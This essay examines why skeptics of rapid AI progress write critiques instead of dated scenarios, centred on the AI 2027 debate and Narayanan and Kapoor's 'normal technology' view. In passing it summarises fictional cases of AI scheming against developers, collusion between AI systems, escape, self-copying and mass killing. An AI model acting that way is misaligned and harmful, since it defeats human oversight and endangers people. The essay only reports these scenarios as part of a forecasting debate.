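# Why AI Progress Skeptics Write Critiques Rather Than Detailed Future Scenarios

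## Scenarios, critiques and bets, and who writes which

People with short timelines, who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something close to it within about ten years, have published long, dated stories of how those years could go. AGI means artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, although definitions vary. Skeptics, here meaning people who doubt, for whatever reason, that AI will transform the world within about ten years, have mostly published critiques of those stories, along with essays, predictions and wagers.

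The best-known story is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, released in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios (*First look*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, wrote a detailed reply. Also in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to arrive gradually. Neither the reply nor the essay is a story with dated events. But a few skeptics have written such stories, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that they are skeptics, so the claim that skeptics write critiques rather than scenarios needs testing before anyone explains it.

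### Four ways to write about the future

A scenario is a connected story of future events, usually dated, written to show one way things could go. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains an AI in late 2025 that is very good at AI research, uses it to do research faster, and by January 2027 is training a successor that never stops learning. Scenario writers do not usually claim that events will go exactly like this. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he thinks it is worthwhile to work through a specific hypothesis in detail even if it is unlikely.

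A forecast is a claim about the future, with a probability or a date, that people can later check. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, put his median for AGI at December 2030, meaning he thought it as likely as not to exist by then. Scenarios can contain forecasts, which let their authors learn something from a story that will certainly turn out wrong as a whole. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their numbers for 2025 with what happened and found progress running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they added that, based on newer data, it was closer to 75%.

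A rebuttal argues that somebody else's claim about the future is wrong or unsupported. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus calls the story fiction rather than science and disputes it step by step. He supposes that it needs eight separate developments, gives each a 5% chance, treats them as independent and multiplies to get about 4 in 100 billion, so the exact story has practically no chance. That is hard to dispute, and Lifland would presumably grant most of it. The calculation is much weaker against the broader claim that something similar could happen soon, because the steps are not independent (an AI that is excellent at research makes the next breakthrough more likely) and many other sequences of events could lead to a similar outcome.

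A critic can rebut a scenario without describing what will happen instead. Marcus makes some predictions but doesn't lay out a sequence of events. He expects errors and invented facts to plague AI agents for years, and he thinks the scenario's timeline is too early by years, if not decades.

In a bet, two people who disagree stake something, usually money, on an outcome both can check. The AI Futures Project offers on its *About Us* page to look for a bet with anyone who disputes one of its forecasts. Bets can be hard to word. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people won't necessarily know whether somebody has built AGI even after the fact. If so, both parties to a bet on "AGI by 2030" could claim the money. Bets therefore tend to suit narrow, measurable claims better than claims about how the world as a whole will look.

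### Three different doubts

"AI skepticism" can refer to any of three claims. In a capability plateau, AI systems stop improving much. In slow diffusion, they keep improving, but firms and institutions take decades to absorb them. In an investment bust, investors withdraw funding from AI because returns fall short. I won't call any of these more skeptical than the others, since a person can hold any one and reject the other two.

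In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. Before a better model can change the economy, companies have to build usable products, people have to learn to work with them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Their example of slow institutional change is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, since on their view neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. Benchmark results are therefore almost no test of their position, but data on how fast firms adopt AI could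 still count against it.

Marcus's doubts are about capability. He argues that the older method of improving models, training them on ever more text, has run into trouble, and that the proposed substitute works only in some areas. Developers can generate endless math problems and verify the answers, so models have improved a lot at math and coding. Nobody knows how to do the same for questions about the effects of a 30% tariff or a drone war between India and Pakistan. Someone could accept this argument and still expect companies to adopt existing systems within a few years.

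A bust can happen without a plateau or slow adoption. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies after 2000 even as the number of people online kept growing, because the returns came too late for them or went to other firms. But the three can cause one another. In one scenario from *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, businesses take years to integrate AI into complex processes. The promised transformation fails to appear, geopolitical tension makes investors nervous, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. Less money for training would presumably slow AI improvement too.

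Narayanan and Kapoor count as skeptics here because they doubt that AI will be transformative within ten years. They tell people from the AI 2027 side that 2027 will look pretty much like 2025, and they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every field). They object to the label, saying that their view could seem skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble and that their expectations for AI's impact on jobs are toward the aggressive end of what economists expect. That objection is reasonable if "skeptic" means someone who thinks AI is overrated. Their view is also the most widely discussed alternative to the AI 2027 view, so leaving them out because of the label would miss the main dispute.

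### How AI 2027 works

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of the story, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Lifland is a competitive forecaster. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Marcus was one of the reviewers, though he says he read only a little of the draft.

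The chapters cover several months each until the end of 2026, then mostly one month each through 2027. What the authors call the AI R&D progress multiplier drives the plot. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The authors estimate that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by only about a quarter if computing power grew as before. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and by the end of 2027 the AIs surpass all humans at all tasks.

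Speeding up research does not remove physical limits, as *AI 2027* acknowledges. Suppose the computing cost of training a given model has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100 it would halve every 3.65 days, but if only five to ten halvings remained before physical limits, the burst would end within 18 to 37 days. A reader who accepts the whole mechanism can therefore still expect a plateau if the limits are close. *AI 2027* bets that they are far away. It also says that its forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than after it, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

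The story in *AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. A whistleblower has leaked evidence that Agent-4, OpenBrain's best AI, may be working against its makers, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal that bypasses the humans, and in mid-2030 the resulting system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, as the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin summarizes it, the US government centralizes computing power, brings in outside overseers and effectively forces the leading company to slow down. Humans keep control, but a small group of officials and executives controls a superintelligence.

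The authors wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending from the same branching point. The technology works in both endings, but people choose to handle it differently. So despite its name, the slowdown ending is not a disappointing-progress future, by which I mean any future with a plateau, slow diffusion or a bust.

Five supplements accompany the story, and the project's *Research* page lists what each supports:

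- compute: AIs trained with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants in use inside companies by 2027
- timelines: AI with superhuman coding ability in 2027
- takeoff: general superintelligence in 2028, about a year after superhuman coding
- AI goals: superhuman AIs that do not share the goals their developers intended
- security: theft of AI models and leaks of valuable research secrets

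In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the supplements turn a cool story into a "research-backed debate contribution". They do give critics something more solid to argue with than a plot. But for timelines, takeoff and security, the project claims only to justify why its prediction is plausible, which is a low bar. Marcus calls the timelines supplement thoughtful but points out that only one of the three forecasts in its opening graph gives superhuman coding even a 50% chance by 2027. He also objects that *AI 2027* puts no probabilities on other scenarios.

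### Why 2027, when the authors expected later

The year in the title is a modal year, the single most likely year for the event. A median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ when a distribution has a long tail on one side, as forecasts of AGI do, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but can hardly arrive much before it. The chance of a late arrival makes the median later without changing the mode.

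Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031 at publication. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published after several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its doomsday. Some of those articles compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Both medians had still moved later by January 2026, Kokotajlo's to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years, and Lifland's to January 2035. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

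In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its foreword explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal forecast. It's a pity this wasn't more prominent from the start, because a title with a year in it reads like a prediction. They concede that they hadn't reported their medians very prominently either.

### Forerunners, companions and replies

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, went year by year to 2026. It anticipated AI that reasons in written steps, US export controls on chips and $100 million training runs, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that its predictions about social effects were much less accurate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AGI by 2027 was plausible, mostly by extending trend lines rather than telling a story. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (February 2025)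 continues well past the point at which AI 2027 ends for humans. The AI Futures Project names Laine's scenario and Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as the sort of alternative scenario for which it would pay $2,500.

The group's sequel, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, came out in July 2026, and the authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s, so even the group's slow future is very fast by other people's standards.

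The skeptics Ed Zitron, a technology writer, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, have also written scenarios. Titotal's is called *Slopworld 2035*.

| Publication | Author | Date | View | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Kokotajlo | August 2021 | short timelines | scenario |
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | short timelines | essays with dated forecasts |
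| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Clymer | February 2025 | short timelines | scenario |
| *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* | Laine | February 2025 | short timelines | scenario |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and others | April 2025 | short timelines | scenario with supplements |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | slow diffusion | essay |
| *Slopworld 2035* | titotal | April 2025 | capability plateau | scenario |
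| *The “AI 2027” Scenario* | Marcus | 2025 | doubts about capability | rebuttal |
| *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* | Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | slow diffusion | essay, partly rebuttal |
| *Advanced AI Possible Futures* | CFG | 2025 | several | set of scenarios |
| *AI 2040* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | short timelines unless governments act | scenario as recommendation |
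| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | short timelines | forecast |

Five of the seven titles by people with short timelines are scenarios, compared with one of the four by skeptics. This is an impression from well-known examples, not a count of published AI scenarios by timeline or outcome. Stories about extinction spread more widely than stories about disappointing software, so the table could underrepresent obscure scenarios by skeptics.

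The way people build scenarios may also filter out some of those in which AI disappoints. CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions about the world, which give 512 combinations. One question was whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. CFG then discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. Two of its rules apply only to worlds without that speedup. One drops worlds with an escalating US–China race, because governments would have less to race for. The other drops worlds in which nobody has worked out how to align very capable AI with its developers' goals, because weaker systems make that problem less urgent. Applied strictly, these two rules remove 192 of the 256 worlds without the speedup and none of the 256 with it. Each rule is defensible, and CFG still kept a scenario in which funding dries up. But a team looking for futures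 that differ in many consequential ways will find most of those differences where AI succeeds.

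## The case that skeptics should write scenarios of their own

On the front page of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project encourages readers who disagree to write their own scenarios and promises thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that he hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, "or at least get people talking specifics about why they disagree."

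The authors want specifics for two reasons. Writing out a whole future made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and if both sides commit to details, anyone can check years later who was right. The interviewer at jasmi.news, a newsletter that hosted Kokotajlo, thinks it takes guts to publish predictions that events can so plainly disprove. Events can disprove dated forecasts too, and those take much less writing, but a story adds the order of events, including who reacts to what and what that makes possible next.

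Kokotajlo and Lifland repeated the invitation when critics responded. After titotal attacked the statistical model behind the story's dates, Lifland replied for both of them. He conceded several mistakes and announced a $500 bounty for finding them, but he still thought superhuman coders (AIs that program better than the best human engineers) were a serious possibility by 2027. He also challenged others to produce a better forecast, though he said plain critiques would help too. An *AI 2027* author told another critic that he really wished people would try writing scenarios, because then readers could compare like with like. He thought basically everyone should write one at least once every few years.

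The AI Futures Project offers bounties of $100 for pointing out an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have led it to write a substantially different story, and $2,500 for an alternative scenario.

### Why one story leaves out the shocks

Another reason to want more than one story is statistical. Max Harms calls the AI 2027 scenario unrealistically smooth in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of very capable AI. He argues that adding a few strange events would make the scenario more like real history, but each particular event would make it less likely.

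The AI Futures Project made the same point with numbers in its roundup of reactions. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a market crash, a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 30% chance of serious public unrest. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The chance of a crash and nothing else is about 15%, and the chance of all three is under 3%. So the most likely single scenario contains no shocks, even though the chance of at least one shock is about two in three.

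So people who take a crash seriously will still leave it out if they write only the most likely story. Anyone who wants to see what a crash would do needs a second story, and people who expect a crash are the obvious ones to write it.

### Scenario scrutiny

Stories can test policies as well as predictions. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group claims that many proposals for handling AGI fall apart once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The method comes to roughly five steps:

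1. Write down the future you expect, in enough detail that particular companies and governments have to do particular things. A single page is better than nothing.
2. Put the policy into the story and ask what happens next. Keep asking.
3. Ask whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If somebody has an obvious move left, the story has to include it.
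4. Change the assumptions. What if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slower and China has time to build its own chip supply chain?
5. Repair the policy, or an earlier part of the story, and go through it again.

In response to the slogan that America must beat China to AGI, the post borrows a question from the pseudonymous writer Gwern: then what? If the US gets there a year ahead, it could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, licensing the technology to Beijing or enjoying faster growth, and the slogan doesn't help anyone choose among these options.

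Liability law does badly in the same way. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster without knowing whether it can trust the system, and its Chinese rival is two months behind. A 2026 law making AI developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't change much at that point, because OpenBrain still has to either continue and risk losing control or stop and lose its lead.

The group also caught a mistake in its own scenario. It wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realized that neither could check the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So the writers added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash program for Covid vaccines, earlier in the story.

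Surviving the test doesn't show that a policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which helps weed out bad bids but doesn't settle who should win. It admits that stories take longer to read than a list of principles and don't show which details the author is sure of. Some readers objected to the third step, since governments often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that the equilibrium question is a sanity check. If a plan only works when a major government acts against its own incentives, that counts against the plan, but its author can still argue that the government will do so. Another reader pointed out that every such story assumes somebody has the authority to pause, inspect or enforce. That seems right, and a writer can ask about that authority at the second step.

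A bigger problem is that the verdict on a policy depends on the scenario. Liability fails in *AI 2027* because events move faster than courts. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI over the next fifteen years, courts have time to act, and the group concedes that liability could then make sense. It recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds. The British Government Office for Science designed its scenarios to test for this. *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures and leaves out any new British policy, so that officials can add one and see how it does in each. The Centre for Future Generations gives policymakers similar advice in *The future of AI*. But a group can only test its policies in the futures it has written.

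### A crash program meets an investment bust

The verification program can serve as an example, with invented dates and details. In 2027, Congress gives a new office a three-year plan to develop devices and inspection methods that the US and China could use to check each other's training runs. Its funding must be renewed each year. The designers expect superhuman coders within about two years. They assume that the relevant chips sit in a few dozen enormous data centers, and that both governments are frightened enough to let inspectors in.

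Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, gives a reason to expect a bust. He argues that AI companies will need fast, successful deployment to justify ever larger investments. The AI Futures Project answers that the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, will take only about a year, and that private demonstrations will keep investors happy for that long. Since they disagree about investors' patience, a skeptic could write a scenario in which it runs out. In early 2028, a leading company misses its revenue target and can't raise its next round of funding. Lenders stop financing data centers, and two rivals cancel their largest training runs.

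After an AI bust, the expected date for superhuman coders slips by years. Members of Congress who voted for an emergency program start to question whether there is an emergency, and the program's office loses its third year of funding. Its budget depended on alarm, which fades long before anyone knows whether the danger has gone away.

The world isn't in equilibrium yet, because creditors own a lot of chips they don't want and sell them cheaply to cloud companies, universities and foreign governments. Hardware that once filled a few dozen buildings ends up in hundreds, and the inspection methods no longer suit the situation. China's government pays for much of its own program in this story, so the program continues and China uses the delay to make more chips at home. The government is also less afraid of an American breakthrough, so it has less reason to admit inspectors.

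The bust helps the program in some ways. Laid-off engineers are easier to hire, used chips make cheap test equipment, and researchers have more time before anyone needs the results. Whether those benefits outweigh the damage depends mostly on whether the office still exists.

If the bust lasts only eighteen months, investors return and training restarts on scattered hardware, with no working inspection methods and no office to develop them. A short bust could therefore be worse for this policy than a long one.

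The repairs are fairly simple. Congress could commit all three years of money at the start and require a register that tracks large batches of chips when their owners sell them. Both would also be useful if progress stayed fast, but someone who tests the program only in a story like *AI 2027*, where money never runs short, has little reason to think of either. A skeptic who knows how lenders and bankrupt companies behave could write a much better version of this story. That is a stronger reason to ask skeptics for scenarios than the hope of proving them wrong later.

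### What critics owe

A critique by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, led to an argument about whether it is acceptable to ask critics for a scenario. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects AGI later than 2027 but mostly sets timelines aside. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario lets the leading AI gain godlike powers without giving enough weight to how everyone else could defend themselves. Kokotajlo responded on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI gather, and asked for an alternative scenario.

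His request came up later in a LessWrong thread about how much standing critics have if they never produce anything themselves. One participant argued that criticism takes little effort to write but a lot to check, so a critic's good constructive work is evidence that an exchange with them will be worth the time. Others replied that people can judge critics by their previous criticisms, and that a valid disproof is valid whoever writes it.

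Another participant found Kokotajlo's request understandable but disliked the trend. A critic can show that a curve has too many adjustable parameters, as titotal did, without predicting the next ten years. Demanding a whole scenario commits the critic to far more claims than the criticism needs, and even small inconveniences discourage people. A defender answered that detailed accounts of the future are scarce, and that whoever has done the most to supply them has the most right to challenge others to a much smaller effort. He compared the critics to people who share a shabby room, never paint it, and then complain about the one person who does. Somebody replied that a person in the room who is allergic to the new potted plants can validly complain without having to redecorate.

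The defender said he saw no evidence that such requests had led to much less criticism. Another participant said that people who only stand around and comment are sometimes valuable, and that an obligation could make them leave or never show up. His argument implies that critics who stay away because they expect a demand leave no evidence. An obligation could also push people into doing something more valuable, and nobody in the thread had data on which happens more often.

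Asking skeptics for scenarios is reasonable for some criticisms and pointless for others. Buterin's objection concerns how other people would respond to a powerful AI, and a story is a good way to work that out. Titotal's concerns whether data support a curve, which no story could settle. A third kind of objection can be discussed in specific terms without a story. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, estimated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data center by 15–17%. The AI Futures Project replied that the computing power used for the largest AI grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a cost increase of this size sets a company with a fixed budget back by five or six weeks.

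### What the call produced

In a roundup of responses within weeks of publication, the AI Futures Project reported many offers to bet, two of which it had confirmed, and one alternative scenario. It also answered six written critiques, none of which took the form of a scenario. This small sample includes only responses the team chose to mention, but it is what one would expect if skeptics prefer ways of disagreeing that take less work.

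The one scenario was *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi. In it, a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power, which only delays the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The team agreed that this could happen but doubted that all the shocks would arrive together.

*A Medium Scenario* came out in June 2025, and its three authors wrote it for the call. It opens with the last Apollo astronauts leaving the Moon in 1972, and its companies have names like ShutAI and DeepSuck. Progress slows in 2025 because tariffs make data centers more expensive and because training models to reason in steps gave only a one-time gain. Businesses still adopt AI agents, which finish in minutes tasks that take an employee a couple of hours, and humans check the results. Social media fills up with AI-generated video.

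Eventually the systems can do anything most people can do on a computer, but they level off at about the mid-to-high 90s percentile of human ability because going further would take more computing power than anyone can supply. Robots run laboratories, machines meet everyone's needs, and people become so absorbed in amusing themselves that humanity never again attempts anything like the Moon landing.

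This is a capability plateau, so it counts as a disappointing-progress future, but its authors aren't skeptics in the sense used here. They use "medium" for a future in which AI has large effects without reaching superintelligence, and they thought at least this much was nearly certain within five to ten years. Their plateau comes after most office work can be automated, so someone who expects AI agents to stay unreliable for years would not recognize it as their own view.

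The story did get people arguing about specifics. Readers asked why robots that can run laboratories couldn't help people reach other stars, and whether religious communities would go on having children. One author answered that the ending didn't mean extinction, but gave a 70% chance of a massive fall in population if events otherwise went as described. The story also has an Anthropic model passing 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, in November 2025, and another reader replied that the top model had been Google's, with 45%.

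Other writers changed parts of *AI 2027* and kept its main premise. Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline*, published in May 2025, branches off in mid-2026 into a more chaotic world where AIs escape human control and copy themselves. He wrote that he hoped to spark debate about rogue AI, a motive skeptics are unlikely to share. A forum writer called shanzson expects slower progress but still a race to superintelligence, until some event frightens governments into regulating it almost to the point of a ban.

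The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have announced a winner of its scenario prize. The 2025 blog posts listed in its *Sitemap* include no title about a prize, though the group could have paid someone privately or mentioned it in a post on another subject. Titotal's $500 was for finding errors. The project's About page gives three examples that would have met the bar, the scenarios by Clymer and Laine and *AI and Leviathan*, but all three predate the call, and none depicts a future in which AI progress disappoints.

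So the call mostly drew people who already expected powerful AI and disagreed about when it would arrive or what it would do. The main scenarios that imagine something else came from outside it. The Centre for Future Generations developed its set with outside experts and consulted the *AI 2027* team only informally. Titotal, an actual skeptic, published *Slopworld 2035* in the same month as *AI 2027*, but the project's roundup doesn't list it. The format of the call may have contributed, because it is easy to branch off from a story if you accept its first two years, and many skeptics don't accept even the beginning.

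## The case for declining to write one

Some skeptics have refused requests like these and explained why. Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions but won't write a story that assigns dates to events in the coming decades. Titotal had already written a story, but he wouldn't offer a statistical model to replace the one he criticized. An argument against one refusal may not apply to the other.

### Four stages and no turning point

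Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write a scenario because of how they think a technology changes an economy. Researchers who study how technologies spread usually distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. For example, scientists worked out electromagnetism, engineers turned it into appliances, and households and factories gradually bought them. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* applies this account to AI and divides the process into four stages. In World Bank conference slides with the same title, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a measure and something that slows it down.

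| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | studies of how much a tool helps its users | models are capable but unreliable |
| Early use | individuals building simple apps | surveys | people need time to learn |
| Adaptation | software tailored to each person | economic indicators | organizations, laws and norms change slowly |

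Good test scores don't guarantee a good product. An AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) gives another reason. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. The agent benchmarks his team examined don't distinguish between these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, it found that accuracy had risen sharply over about two years while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

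Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators and keeping everything else the same, which didn't work. They eventually realized that they could send power wherever they needed it and rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan says this took 40 years and also required changes in labor law and in how firms trained, hired and fired workers. He expects AI to need a similar reorganization of work, which he says hasn't really started, even in software engineering.

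Suppose, for illustration, that in some industry a better model takes 2 years to develop, a good product 3 more, learning to use it 5 and reorganizing around it 25, for a total of 35 years. If AI research became ten times faster, the first stage would shrink to about ten weeks, but the total would still be more than 33 years. The numbers would differ between industries, so even if every estimate were right, there would be no single year in which the economy changed. The chain therefore has no equivalent of the moment in *AI 2027* when AIs take over AI research and everything else speeds up.

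All this assumes that the 25 years would not get shorter. If better AI also helped firms redesign themselves or led officials to change the rules, faster research would matter much more.

### Why they won't describe 2035

The AI 2027 authors have asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and they consider the lack of a concrete answer a defect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the pair reply that such scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the AI 2027 authors' worldview.

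Their best argument is that technical progress is easier to foresee than its social effects. They say no one can predict AI's social effects three to five years ahead, even if AI capabilities stop advancing. Most observers didn't expect AI companions to become so common, or chatbots to contribute to what people call AI psychosis. Many people did think AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but it hadn't materialized when the guide came out in September 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 story also supports their argument, because it was much less accurate about social effects than about technology.

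Someone who believes AI will diffuse slowly is at a disadvantage in writing a scenario. *AI 2027* can base much of its plot on trends in computing power and AI research. A story about slow diffusion consists mostly of lawsuits, reorganizations, professional rules and changing habits, which even good forecasters tend to get wrong. That is a good reason to distrust any single story of that kind, but uncertainty about how people will react is, if anything, more reason to think through several possible reactions.

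Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people and institutions can choose among radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, which makes their view as much a prescription as a prediction. That doesn't make scenarios meaningless, since a scenario can cover more than one choice. *AI 2027* has two endings, one for each result of a committee vote.

The two sides disagree about the present as well as the future, including how fast people are adopting AI now. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that unless measurement improves, effort spent on prediction will be misdirected, because nobody will be able to settle who was right. They want to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents pass important thresholds. Their argument is a good reason to be wary of vague forecasts, but it matters less for a scenario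 meant to test a policy, which can be useful even if nobody ever scores it.

### The future they did describe

Part II of *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's. It leaves out superintelligence, which the authors think is incoherent as usually conceived, and people and organizations remain in control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarized this as a likely division of labor between humans and AI. According to Narayanan's slides, most work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, a change he compares to the Industrial Revolution. His short answer about the future of labor is that everything will change yet mostly stay the same.

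In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He says only the middle part is shrinking, and that it was about a third of the job to begin with. He expects AI researchers to spend more time evaluating systems and less time building them, and suggests that perhaps half the papers at a conference like the one he was addressing should be about evaluation. He also expects new jobs in science for people who turn AI's solutions into something humans understand.

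Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to describe a distant future in some detail, but they leave out the path to it. Part II has no dates, no bankrupt companies and no government passing the wrong law, so it isn't a scenario in the sense of a connected story of events. They do call it one, though, writing in the guide that "if and when the scenario we describe in Part II materializes", it will be easier to anticipate what comes next.

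"AI as Normal Technology" compares looking beyond the world it describes in Part II to trying to foresee electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Thinking about an industrial world would have been useful then, it says, but predicting those inventions would have been futile. Part II is a reasonable place to stop, but the analogy doesn't explain why the paper skips the years before it, which are closer and which it says institutions should be preparing for.

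At least one reader has trouble filling in those years. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* expresses a worry about overestimating both the AI capabilities and the social change that the view implies. It tentatively interprets the view as gradual progress over a few decades to something very much like AGI, able to do much of what people do. Another reader could take the word "normal" to mean much less change. Even an inaccurate scenario would help here, because it would have to specify how many people still have jobs.

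Narayanan already tells this kind of story about the past. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are now more of them, partly because demand rises when a task gets faster and cheaper. There are also about as many translators as before, although AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Rising demand could also drive a story set in 2035, in which a hospital scans five times as many patients and can't hire enough radiologists to sign the reports.

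At one point in the keynote he begins something similar, saying that if coding agents learn to write ten-million-line programs without filling them with bugs, each team might have its own software and software companies might no longer be necessary. He warns twice that he is speculating, then moves on. A scenario writer would ask what happens next to those companies' employees and customers.

### Alexander's reply, and theirs to him

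Alexander replied for the AI 2027 team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, eventually producing AIs so capable that the original essay's claims about what AI can't do won't matter.

He also disputes that diffusion is slow. The essay relies on examples such as hospital tools for predicting sepsis, where institutions buy cautiously and old statistical methods have lasted for decades. Alexander says the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most conservative ones. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Doctors could use ChatGPT without a hospital's approval, which they would need for a sepsis tool.

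Narayanan and Kapoor respond that access to a tool, or even occasional use, isn't the same as diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Those figures and Alexander's are hard to reconcile unless the surveys asked different questions or different doctors. Neither set of figures measures how much a doctor's job has changed, which is the evidence required for the argument about adaptation.

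Alexander's case doesn't depend on ordinary doctors, because the actors who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and are good at using AI, and he expects that once they have superintelligence they can use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This may also be why his side finds scenarios easier to write. Their story can follow a few organizations, while a story about slow diffusion has to cover schools, insurers, courts and many others.

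The essay's example of a speed limit on AI progress is self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers couldn't safely let them practice at scale. Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He thinks this shows that current AIs learn inefficiently from data, a weakness that future AIs may not have. This is a good reply about driving, but it applies less to drug trials, which Narayanan says often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, because patients take time to get better or worse however clever the researcher is.

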